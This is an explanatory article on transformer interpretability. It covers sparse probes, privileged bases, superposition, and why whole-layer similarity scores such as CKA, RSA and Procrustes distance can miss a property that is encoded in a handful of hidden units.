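# Finding a property in a few hidden units of a transformer when whole-layer similarity does not show it

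## Hidden units, probes and the two ways a layer can hold a property

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and the last layer predicts the next token. A layer's activations are the numbers the model computes at that layer, and a hidden unit is one coordinate of the activation vector.

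Researchers often want to know whether a transformer layer holds some property of the text, for instance that it is in French or that an answer in it is false. One approach compares the layer's activations across texts or models using a single similarity score over all units. Another looks for particular units that track the property. The two approaches can give very different results, because a property may be held in only five of four thousand units, and the overall score may hardly change when those five do. How can a researcher find such a property, and how much can they conclude if a few units predict it?

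### Inside a transformer layer

Every token has a running vector, the residual stream, which passes through the whole model. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block (also known as an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), and each block takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this for layer $i$ as

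$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $r$ is the residual stream, $a$ the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP works on each position separately. It normalises the residual vector (the function $\gamma$ below), multiplies it by a matrix that usually maps it into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each resulting number on its own, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the residual stream:

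$$h = \sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(r) + b_{\text{in}}\big), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,h + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The simplest common choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many recent models use gated units, where two matrices each produce a number for unit $i$, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and the unit's activation is $h_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, in the notation of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026).

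The coordinates of $h$ are the neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses "neuron" only for these post-nonlinearity coordinates. Much of the literature, especially on the older text-encoding transformer BERT, uses the word for any hidden unit, including coordinates of a layer's output. The paper studies models from Pythia, an open research suite, that range from about 12,000 neurons (at 70 million parameters) to about 524,000 (at 6.9 billion).

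### Probes and two kinds of encoding

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method. A researcher runs a trained model $f$ on texts $x$ with labels $z$ (such as French or not French) and records the activations $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$. The researcher then fits a second function $g$ to predict the labels from those activations, without changing $f$, and scores $g$ on texts outside its training set. The score depends on the probe and the labelled dataset as well as on the model.

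For a linear probe and a yes-or-no property, $g$ is a weighted sum of the units pushed through a logistic curve:

$$P(z = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}, \qquad w \cdot h = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j h_j .$$

A dense probe may give non-zero weights to all $d$ units. A $k$-sparse probe may give non-zero weights to at most $k$ units, so with $k=1$ it reduces to a threshold on a single unit. Choosing which $k$ units to use is the hard part, since a layer of 4,096 units has roughly $10^{16}$ subsets of size five.

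An encoding is localised if a small subset of units is enough to read the property, and distributed if reading it takes a combination of many units. Neuroscientists make a similar distinction between a local code (one cell for one specific stimulus, as with the cell that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston), a sparse code in a small group of cells, and a population code across a whole brain region. Many encodings in language models fall between the extremes. Gurnee and colleagues count a property spread over two to five neurons as distributed, though sparsely so, and consider properties that align with no neurons at all the most distributed. Their results for false statements suggested a highly distributed encoding, with probes improving until $k$, the number of neurons they could use, reached about 1,024, where the best layer gave 90% accuracy.

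How localised an encoding looks also depends on the property in question. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates this with coloured shapes, an example from Thorpe's 1989 work on neural codes. Suppose a layer has one unit for each combination of colour and shape, such as red circle or red square. No single unit stands for red, but a linear probe for red can still classify every case correctly by putting weight on all the units for red shapes. If there are four shapes, a probe needs four units to detect red but only one to detect a red circle.

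### Why "a few units" depends on the axes

Counting units presupposes a choice of coordinate axes, and a two-unit layer is enough to show why. Let $h_1$ be $+1$ for French text and $-1$ otherwise, and let $h_2$ be $+1$ for a question and $-1$ for a statement. All four combinations are equally common. Now rotate the activations by 45 degrees, which gives new units

$$u_1 = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

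| Text | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French question | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| French statement | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Other question | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Other statement | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

Before the rotation, a 1-sparse probe on $h_1$ detects French perfectly. Afterwards, $u_1$ is 0 both for French questions and for statements in other languages, so any threshold on $u_1$ puts those two groups on the same side, and the best possible accuracy is 75%. A probe on $u_2$ is also limited to 75%. A dense probe still detects French perfectly, because $u_1 + u_2$ equals $\sqrt{2}\,h_1$, which is positive exactly when the text is French.

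More generally, for any rotation matrix $R$, $(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w\cdot h$, so a dense probe with weights $w$ on the original layer gives the same output as one with weights $Rw$ on the rotated layer. Rotation also preserves all lengths, angles and distances, so it doesn't change any score computed from them, such as cosine similarity, linear CKA, or RSA on Euclidean distances. Two layers that differ only by a rotation get a perfect linear CKA score even if one of them has a French unit and the other has none.

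The dilution gets much worse with more units. A random rotation in $d$ dimensions leaves each coordinate with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of a feature's magnitude, or about 3% for $d = 1{,}280$.

For neurons, there is a reason to prefer the axes a model comes with. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the term "privileged basis" for axes that something in the architecture makes special. In an MLP, the elementwise nonlinearity does this. For example, a ReLU turns the pre-activation vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$, and a 45-degree rotation then turns that into $(0.71, 0.71)$. If the rotation comes first, it gives $(1.41, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, one can't in general rotate the neurons and compensate in the neighbouring weight matrices, and training has some incentive to line features up with single neurons. Elhage and colleagues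 stress that this is only an incentive and that features often fail to line up.

Evidence suggests that the neuron axes are meaningful in practice. Gurnee and colleagues trained 1-sparse probes for compound words such as "social security", once on individual neurons and once on the same activations multiplied by a random matrix. Probes on the 50 best neurons outperformed those on the 50 best random combinations. Arora and colleagues found a larger gap with a different method. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of units that preserve a behaviour (here, choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject) when all other units are frozen at their average values. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates. The MLP output is a linear map of those same neurons, so multiplying by a matrix can make a sparse behaviour look diffuse.

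There is less reason to treat individual residual-stream coordinates as meaningful units, because every block reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices that can absorb a rotation of the stream. With RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, the model's function stays exactly the same if the embeddings, all layers and the output matrix share one rotation (*ARO*, 2026). Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this on a 200-million-parameter model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* and found that the loss changed by less than it varies between random seeds.

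In the same experiments, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had extreme values, which would not be expected if the axes were arbitrary. The three researchers ruled out normalisation and made a strong case against rounding error, which left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the main suspected cause. Adam scales each weight's step by that weight's gradient history, so its steps depend on the axes. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, then trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, whose steps don't depend on the axes. They measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for bell-curve activations and grows as outliers appear. This measure passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that,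 in a much smaller matrix-fitting task, rotating the axes changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size and left gradient descent's solution the same to within rounding.

I shouldn't read much into the outliers, though, because these experiments measure how large a coordinate gets and don't show whether it tracks a property.

The effect may also be weaker in newer models such as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, which was trained with a variant of the Muon optimizer. Muon, which *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compares with Adam, rescales whole gradient matrices instead of single weights. The axes also do not carry over between models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared separately trained copies of small transformers, up to Pythia-70m, and found that their residual streams differ by what looks like a random rotation. A failed 1-sparse probe on the residual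 stream therefore shows little, because the property may lie along a single direction that spans many coordinates.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Even on privileged axes, a layer may have more features than units. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. Because the directions overlap, features interfere with each other, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too. This interference is low if few features are active at any moment. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes this regime as active features ≪ neurons ≪ features.

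Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a toy network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it kept four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

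A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Superposition makes such neurons unavoidable, but they can also occur without it. In the rotation example, $u_1$ responds to both language and sentence type, even though the layer has only two features for its two units. Polysemanticity can be hard to see in a neuron's strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that these are about as easy to interpret as those of learned features, while samples from the neuron's full range are noticeably more mixed. A neuron found by sparse probing may therefore separate French from English very well in one dataset and still respond to a good deal besides French.

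### Three claims about a small subset

If a sparse probe that reads only a subset $S$ of units scores well, the result directly supports only the claim that the property can be decoded from $S$ on texts the probe did not train on. The units may still respond most strongly to texts without the property. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed neurons for 1,500 two-word phrases and got a mean AUC of 0.988, meaning that a random text with the phrase outscored a random text without it almost 99% of the time. Yet the passage that activated each chosen neuron most strongly contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases.

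A stronger claim is that $S$ predicts the property better than nearly all other subsets of the same size. A layer may hold the property redundantly, in which case thousands of five-unit subsets would predict it equally well and the search returned one of them. Testing the stronger claim therefore requires comparing the score of $S$ with the scores of other subsets.

For safety or editing, the claim that usually matters most is that the model uses $S$, meaning that the activations of these units affect its output through the property in question. Belinkov regards the gap between decoding and use as a main limitation of probing, since the probe and the model never interact and the probe's accuracy establishes only a correlation. Neuroscience has the same problem. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate "sensitivity",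 where a neural response carries information about a feature, from "functionality", where later processing relies on that response. (Their "specificity" measures how much of the response's variation the feature explains, not whether $S$ is special.) In their example, a person decides whether to eat an apple. A brain area that only picks up spillover from the cells tracking ripeness also carries information about ripeness, but plays no part in the decision. Experimenters can distinguish sensitivity from functionality by intervening. When they stimulated motion-sensitive cells in monkeys, the animals' reports of motion shifted towards the cells' preferred direction. The equivalent test in a language model is to overwrite the activations of $S$ and see whether the output changes accordingly.

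## How whole-layer similarity scores average a small signal away

Rotation is one reason a whole-layer similarity score can miss a French unit. Even without rotation, the score can miss one because it sums over thousands of units, and five of them usually contribute very little to the total.

### Four scores

Cosine similarity compares two activation vectors $x$ and $y$ by the angle between them:

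$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

The other three scores compare two layers on the same $n$ inputs. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit of the first layer, and let $Y$ be the corresponding matrix for the second layer, which may have a different number of units. Both matrices are centred by subtracting each column's mean.

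Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the usual procedure. For each layer, the researcher computes a table $D$ of dissimilarities between every pair of inputs, for instance the Euclidean distance, or one minus the correlation between the two activation patterns. The score is then the correlation between the entries above the diagonal of the two tables:

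$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(D^X_{ij},\, D^Y_{ij}\big).$$

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) became a standard tool for neural networks through Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Its formula is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of $X^\top Y$ is $n$ times the covariance between a unit of one layer and a unit of the other. The numerator also equals the sum of products of matching entries in $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, the two tables of dot products between inputs. CKA is therefore a close relative of RSA, and Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, cite a proof that the two are equivalent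 once RSA includes an extra centring step.

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one layer until it fits the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining gap:

$$\mathcal{P}(X,Y) = \min_{R}\, \|X - YR\|_F, \qquad R^\top R = I.$$

If the layers differ in width, columns of zeros pad the narrower one. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) also defines an angular form, which first divides out each layer's overall size.

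| Score | Input | Output | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | two vectors | −1 to 1 | rescaling either vector; rotating both together |
| RSA (Euclidean distances) | two distance tables | −1 to 1 | shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either layer |
| Linear CKA | two centred matrices | 0 to 1 | the same as for RSA |
| Procrustes | two centred matrices | 0 upwards | shifting, rotating or reflecting either layer; for the angular form, also uniform rescaling |

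These scores do well at what they were designed for, which is comparing whole layers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image network from different random starting points and, for each layer of one copy, looked for the most similar layer in another. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time. With indexes based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, it was the corresponding layer between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time. On transformers, all the indexes did reasonably well. Matching layers depends on their overall similarity, which a property held in five units barely affects.

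### A toy layer, step by step

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units. Five of them equal $+1$ when the input has some yes-or-no property and $-1$ when it doesn't. Half of the inputs have the property. The other 995 units represent everything else in the layer. They are independent of the property and of each other, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

A probe needs only one of the five units. A threshold at zero classifies every input correctly.

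**Cosine.** Compare two inputs that differ only in the property. The 995 other units contribute about 995 to the dot product, since each contributes its own square, which averages 1. The five property units contribute $5 \times (1 \times -1) = -5$. Both vectors have a squared length of about 1,000, so

$$\cos \approx \frac{995 - 5}{1000} = 0.99.$$

Comparing two unrelated inputs doesn't reveal the property either. Their cosine averages 0.005 if they share the property and −0.005 if they don't, but chance overlap between the other units moves it up or down by about 0.03.

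**CKA.** Now delete the five units and compare the damaged layer $Y$ with the intact layer $X$. With many inputs, $X^\top X/n$ approaches the table of covariances between units. The five property units are copies of each other, so they form a 5-by-5 block of ones, whose squares sum to 25. The other units have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which adds 995. Deleting the property units leaves 995 in $Y^\top Y/n$, and the same 995 in $X^\top Y/n$. The factors of $n$ cancel, giving

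$$\text{CKA} = \frac{995}{\sqrt{1020}\,\sqrt{995}} = \sqrt{\frac{995}{1020}} \approx 0.988.$$

The damaged layer can no longer separate the two classes at all, and CKA has dropped by about 0.012. With fewer inputs the drop is even smaller, because chance correlations among the 995 units inflate all three norms. At 1,000 inputs CKA would be about 0.994. (Neuroscientists face the opposite bias. Kang and colleagues show that recording only a sample of a brain area's neurons pushes CKA down. In a language model, one can read every unit.)

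Next, let one of the 995 units have a variance of 100. Its square, 10,000, swamps the rest of the sum:

$$\text{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{994 + 10000}{994 + 10000 + 25}} \approx 0.999.$$

**Procrustes.** No rotation can restore the deleted units, so the best fit leaves a squared gap of 5 per input, out of a total squared size of 1,000. The cosine of the Procrustes angle is $\sqrt{995/1000} \approx 0.9975$.

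**RSA.** RSA can also compare the layer with a hypothesis. Here the second table holds 0 for two inputs that agree on the property and 1 for two that don't. The first table holds squared Euclidean distances. For a pair of inputs, the five property units add 0 to the squared distance if the inputs agree and $5 \times 2^2 = 20$ if they differ, so this part has a standard deviation of 10 over all pairs. Each of the other units adds a squared difference with mean 2 and variance 8. Over 995 units that gives a variance of 7,960, or a standard deviation of about 89. The correlation with the hypothesis is

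$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{100 + 7960}} \approx 0.11.$$

If RSA instead compares the intact layer with the damaged one, the correlation between their distance tables is $\sqrt{7960/8060} \approx 0.994$.

### Share of variance, not number of units

Three variants of the layer show that the number of units isn't what determines whether five of them affect a score over a thousand.

| Layer | Cosine when the property flips | CKA after removing the property | Angular Procrustes score after removing it | RSA against the property | Best single unit |
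|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five units at ±1, 995 others | 0.99 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.11 | 100% |
| The same, with one other unit at variance 100 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.957 | 0.03 | 100% |
| One unit at ±10, 999 others | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.805 | 0.91 | 100% |
| 1,000 units, with ±0.1 added to 500 of them | 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.955 | 0.11 | 54% |

In the third row, the property is encoded in a single unit, and all four scores respond clearly. Deleting that unit lowers CKA to 0.30. In the last row, the property is spread over half the layer, and the scores are nearly the same as in the first row. A dense probe would classify about 99% of inputs correctly in that layer, but no single unit exceeds 54%. The scores therefore depend on how much variance the property accounts for and can't distinguish a localised encoding from a distributed one.

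If the property makes up a share $p$ of the squared length, flipping it gives a cosine of $1 - 2p$. In the first row $p = 5/1000$, and in the third $p = 100/1099$.

CKA uses a different share. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite it in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variance, then most of what is left, and so on. Let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be $n$ times the variances of the components of the two layers, and let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be unit vectors that hold the inputs' values on each component. Then

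$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\, \mu_j\, (u_i \cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

Each match between two components counts in proportion to the product of their variances. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, work out what follows for a single component. If one replaces component $k$ with random noise of the same variance, then

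$$\text{CKA} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{NBS} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

The normalised Bures similarity (NBS) is the cosine of the Procrustes angle. It falls in proportion to a component's variance, whereas CKA falls with the square of that variance. Both relationships held in recordings from five experiments with monkeys.

In the toy layer, the five identical units act as one component with a variance of 5, the largest in the layer. That gives the property 2.5% of the squared variances (25 of 1,020) but only 0.5% of the variance (5 of 1,000). Squaring helps the property here. Once another unit has a variance of 100, squaring hurts it: the property's share of the squared variances falls to about 0.2%, while its share of the variance stays close to 0.5%. (Deleting a component, as in the toy calculations, gives the square root of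 these values.)

The angular Procrustes score of 0.955 is lower than the CKA of 0.988 partly because the two measures use different scales. Cloos and colleagues convert the angle into a score with $1 - 2\arccos(\text{NBS})/\pi$, and the arccosine is very steep near 1, so an NBS of 0.9975 becomes 0.955. They found no single threshold for a good score that worked across measures and datasets.

Giving every direction equal weight, as CCA does, would not fix the problem. CCA would treat the property as one direction out of 996, because the five copies count as one. If noise replaced that direction, the mean squared correlation would still be $995/996$, or about 0.999. Equal weighting would also hide the unit at ±10.

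Transformers do have units like the one with variance 100, such as the extreme residual-stream coordinates from the previous section. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate similarity measures in language models. These dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two older models, the average cosine similarity between tokens in first position is above 0.99, whatever the tokens are. For tokens elsewhere, it is 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. A high-variance unit is easy to notice, but it makes weaker properties harder to find. Rescaling every unit to variance 1 before the comparison would remove this effect, but the toy layer's score would only fall from 0.999 back to 0.988, which is still too close to 1 to give much warning.

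### RSA can test a named property

An RSA correlation of 0.11 is low, but a researcher with a hypothesis can still detect it. For any one pair of inputs, the property changes the squared distance by 20 against a background spread of 89, so a single pair is almost no evidence. But 200 inputs give 19,900 pairs, and shuffling the property labels among the inputs would usually give a correlation within 0.01 of zero, far from 0.11.

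Nili and colleagues recommend this kind of shuffling when there are too few subjects to test across them. Pairs that share an input aren't independent, so the 19,900 distances can't be treated as separate observations. Shuffling whole inputs preserves that dependence. They also recommend Kendall's $\tau_A$, a rank correlation, when any of the tables being compared has many tied values, as a same/different table does. In the toy layer $\tau_A$ would be around 0.06, and its maximum for a balanced property is 0.5. In their simulated example, several models had very small correlations with the reference table, and all but one were still statistically significant. They regard significance as a very low bar for explaining a brain area, since many models will account for some of the variance. It may be enough for the narrower question of whether a layer carries the property at all.

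The extra centring step that turns RSA into CKA helps a little. Some inputs have unusually long activation vectors, which put them far from every other input and add noise to the distances. Centring removes this noise and raises the correlation in the toy example from 0.11 to about 0.16.

All of this requires labels for the property. A researcher who has only the intact layer and the damaged one, and gets a CKA of 0.988, can't tell whether the layer has lost the property or 25 units of something else. Deleting 25 of the ordinary units instead would have given exactly the same score, because 25 variances of 1 contribute as much to the sum of squares as the 5-by-5 block of ones. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses CKA to compare language models trained from different random seeds, cautions that neither CKA nor any other global similarity statistic identifies which features two models share.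 Even a significant RSA result doesn't show which five units carry the property.

### CKA as an average over decoding tasks

The toy layer suggests that CKA combines many separate comparisons of what one can read from two layers. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves a version of this, showing that CKA equals the average agreement between linear readouts of the two layers, normalised to run from 0 to 1.

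They start with one decoding task: a target value $z_i$ for each of the $n$ inputs, such as $+1$ for French and $-1$ for other languages. A linear readout of the first layer predicts $Xw$. The best weights, in their set-up, maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\, z^\top X w \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\, w^\top G\, w,$$

where the first term rewards predictions that line up with the target and the second penalises large weights. Different choices of the matrix $G$ lead to different similarity scores. For CKA, $G$ is a constant $b$ times the identity matrix, so the penalty falls equally on all weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w^* = X^\top z/(nb)$, and the readout's output is

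$$X w^* = K_X z, \qquad K_X = \frac{1}{nb}\, X X^\top .$$

The second layer's best readout of the same target outputs $K_Y z$. The agreement on this task is the dot product of the two outputs, $z^\top K_X K_Y\, z$.

The last step is to average over tasks. If the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average of $z^\top K_X K_Y\, z$ is the trace of $K_X K_Y$, the sum of its diagonal entries. This trace is proportional to $\|X^\top Y\|_F^2$, the numerator of CKA. Dividing the trace by $\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_X K_X)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_Y K_Y)}$ gives CKA.

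In the toy layer, complete failure on one task barely changes this average. The calculation is simplest if $b = 1$, targets are scaled to length 1, and the units are exactly uncorrelated over the inputs. When the target is the property, the intact layer's readout returns 5 times the target and the damaged layer's returns 0. The agreement between them is therefore 0, while the intact layer's agreement with itself is 25. When the target is the values of one of the other 995 units, both layers return it unchanged and the agreement is 1. Over all these tasks, the agreements add up to 1,020 for the intact layer with itself and 995 for the intact layer with the damaged one. These are the same numbers that produced 0.988, and the difference of 25 between them comes entirely from the property.

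Most of the tasks in the average are also ones that no one would choose. With uncorrelated targets, a random labelling of the inputs counts as much as one that separates French from other languages, and almost all possible labellings are close to random. Harvey and colleagues note that one could choose a different distribution of tasks to give more weight to those of interest.

They also derive two alternatives to the average. Among all targets of length 1, the best-case and worst-case agreements are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

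$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X\big).$$

For the intact and damaged toy layers, these are 1 and 0, and the property is one of the targets that reach the worst case. But the worst case can't be used to detect the damage that CKA misses, because it is 0 or below whenever there are more inputs than units in either layer. Some target then can't be read at all from one of the layers. Even two identical layers would get 0. The version for a fixed task is more useful, since it gives 25 for identical layers and 0 for the damaged one. Harvey and colleagues suggest it for comparisons that start from a hypothesis. Like a probe, it requires knowing the property in advance.

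Unlike an ordinary probe, the readout behind CKA doesn't compensate for a unit's scale, so a unit with small activations also gets a small weight. If the five property units took the values ±0.01 instead of ±1, their agreement score would fall from 25 to 0.00000025, even though a threshold on any one of them would still classify the property perfectly.

Procrustes distance is stricter than this average. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised layers implies that the average gap between their readouts is also small. The average gap can be small even when the Procrustes distance is large, particularly when the layers differ along many directions at once. But the guarantee still concerns an average over tasks, and deleting the five units left the Procrustes distance small.

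### When similarity does imply shared function

If two layers were identical, every property readable from one would be readable from the other. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, address how far two layers can differ before this stops holding. They measure information relative to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors one is willing to use, such as all linear ones. The usable information a layer gives about a property is the lowest prediction loss the family can reach without the activations, minus the lowest loss it can reach with them.

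Two layers are functionally similar for a property if, given either layer, the other adds no usable information about that property. They are representationally similar if, given either layer, the other adds no usable information about the whole input. Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity for every property that is a fixed function of the input. The proof assumes that predictors in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can map each layer onto the other without loss, and that chaining two predictors in $\mathcal{V}$ gives another predictor in $\mathcal{V}$.

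The practical score for representational similarity is the fraction of one layer's variance that the other can predict ($R^2$), taken in the worse of the two directions. The theorem covers only a perfect score. The intact toy layer predicts all of the damaged layer's variance, and the damaged layer predicts 995 of the intact layer's 1,000 units of variance, so the score is 0.995. Yet accuracy on the property is 100% in the intact layer and 50% in the damaged one. A score just below 1 therefore does not guarantee that both layers carry a property if that property could fit in the unpredicted variance.

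Sparse probes can fail the condition on chaining. In the two-unit example from the previous section, a rotation maps one layer onto the other without loss, yet a one-unit probe's accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. The theorem doesn't apply because a rotation followed by a one-unit probe is a two-unit probe, which is outside the family of one-unit probes.

Almudévar and Ortega tested the theory with 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image models. They measured function by stitching. They trained a simple map from one layer to another, let the second model finish the computation, and divided the resulting accuracy by that model's normal accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that this ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1. In the simplest networks, their $R^2$ measure accounted for about 94% of the variation in CKA and 91% in RSA, two standard similarity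 scores.

This is decent evidence that high similarity usually goes with shared function on the tasks a model was trained for. It's weaker evidence about a small signal, because the models were classifying images, and a classifier's own classes tend to account for much of the variance in its activations. In the final layers that Kornblith and colleagues compared, two networks shared about ten dimensions, and the dataset had ten classes. A minor property would affect the score far less. The experiments also included no transformers.

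Low similarity doesn't rule out a shared property either. In the image models, layers often worked equally well for classification despite low representational similarity. In a toy example, two layers have the same five property units and 995 unrelated units each. Only the 5-by-5 block of property units matches, so CKA is $25/1020$, or about 0.025, even though a single unit in each layer classifies every input correctly.

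## Experiments in which similarity stayed high while information differed

The toy layer was built so that whole-layer similarity would not show its property. In a trained network, most of the useful information might lie in high-variance directions, in which case whole-layer scores would rarely miss anything important. Several groups have tested this on trained networks, but none removed a known handful of units from a language model and recomputed CKA. How far each result applies to small subsets of units therefore depends on what the experimenters changed.

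### Deleting BERT's low-variance directions

Later studies build on an experiment by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They took a layer of BERT base, which has 768 units, and deleted more and more of its principal components, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews and measured the distance between the reduced layer and the original. They judged whether a distance was large by comparing it with the average distance between BERT models that differ only in their random seed.

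In the last layer, about 745 of the 768 components (97%) had to be removed before the CKA distance (one minus CKA) from the original layer exceeded the distance expected for a retrained copy of the model. By then, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, so it had lost more than half of its margin over guessing (50%).

Ding and colleagues ran the same test on Procrustes distance and on projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a version of canonical correlation analysis that gives more weight to directions accounting for more of the layer's activity. They also ran two larger versions of the test to see how closely each distance tracked changes in probe accuracy. The layers differed in how many components remained in one version and in depth in the other. The last two columns give the rank correlations.

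| Measure | Components deleted before the distance passes the yardstick | Probe accuracy at that point | Rank correlation, deletion | Rank correlation, depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.87 | 0.83 |

PWCCA does poorly when comparing models trained from different seeds, though it otherwise looks like the best choice here. The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds was greater than the distance from either layer to any other layer of its own model. Ding and colleagues suggest that a new seed mainly adds noise to unimportant components, and that CCA gives those components too much weight. So a measure that picks up small directions will also pick up noise, and making CKA more sensitive is not enough to fix it. Procrustes distance was the best compromise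 of the three.

These deletions removed low-variance directions, not small sets of units. Each principal component is a weighted combination of all 768 units, so nearly every unit would still be active after 745 deletions. The experiment shows that a layer can lose usable information while CKA changes little, but not that the information was in a few units. It applies to a five-unit property only by analogy, and only if those units together have little variance.

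Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh (2024), in *Normalized Space Alignment*, found a similar result outside BERT. They repeated the deletions on ResNet-18, an image network, and CKA detected the change only after they had removed 99% of the components. Their own measure, which compares normalised distances between inputs, detected it earlier, but still only after they had removed about 90%.

Models with similar layers can also behave differently. Ding and colleagues compared 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same task with different seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on a set of misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. Three measures of the distance between layers correlated moderately with these differences, with rank correlations from 0.46 for CKA to 0.57 for PWCCA. In another set of 100 models, none of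 the three correlations exceeded 0.13 on a test of numerical reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used CKA to compare 14 language models on 800 problems and reports that their representations are similar but their reasoning differs. We don't know how many units account for the differences in either study.

### An easy feature and a hard one

A similarity score is easier to interpret when we know what the network has learned. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small four-layer network on 32 binary inputs to report two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. After training, the network got both features right on every held-out example.

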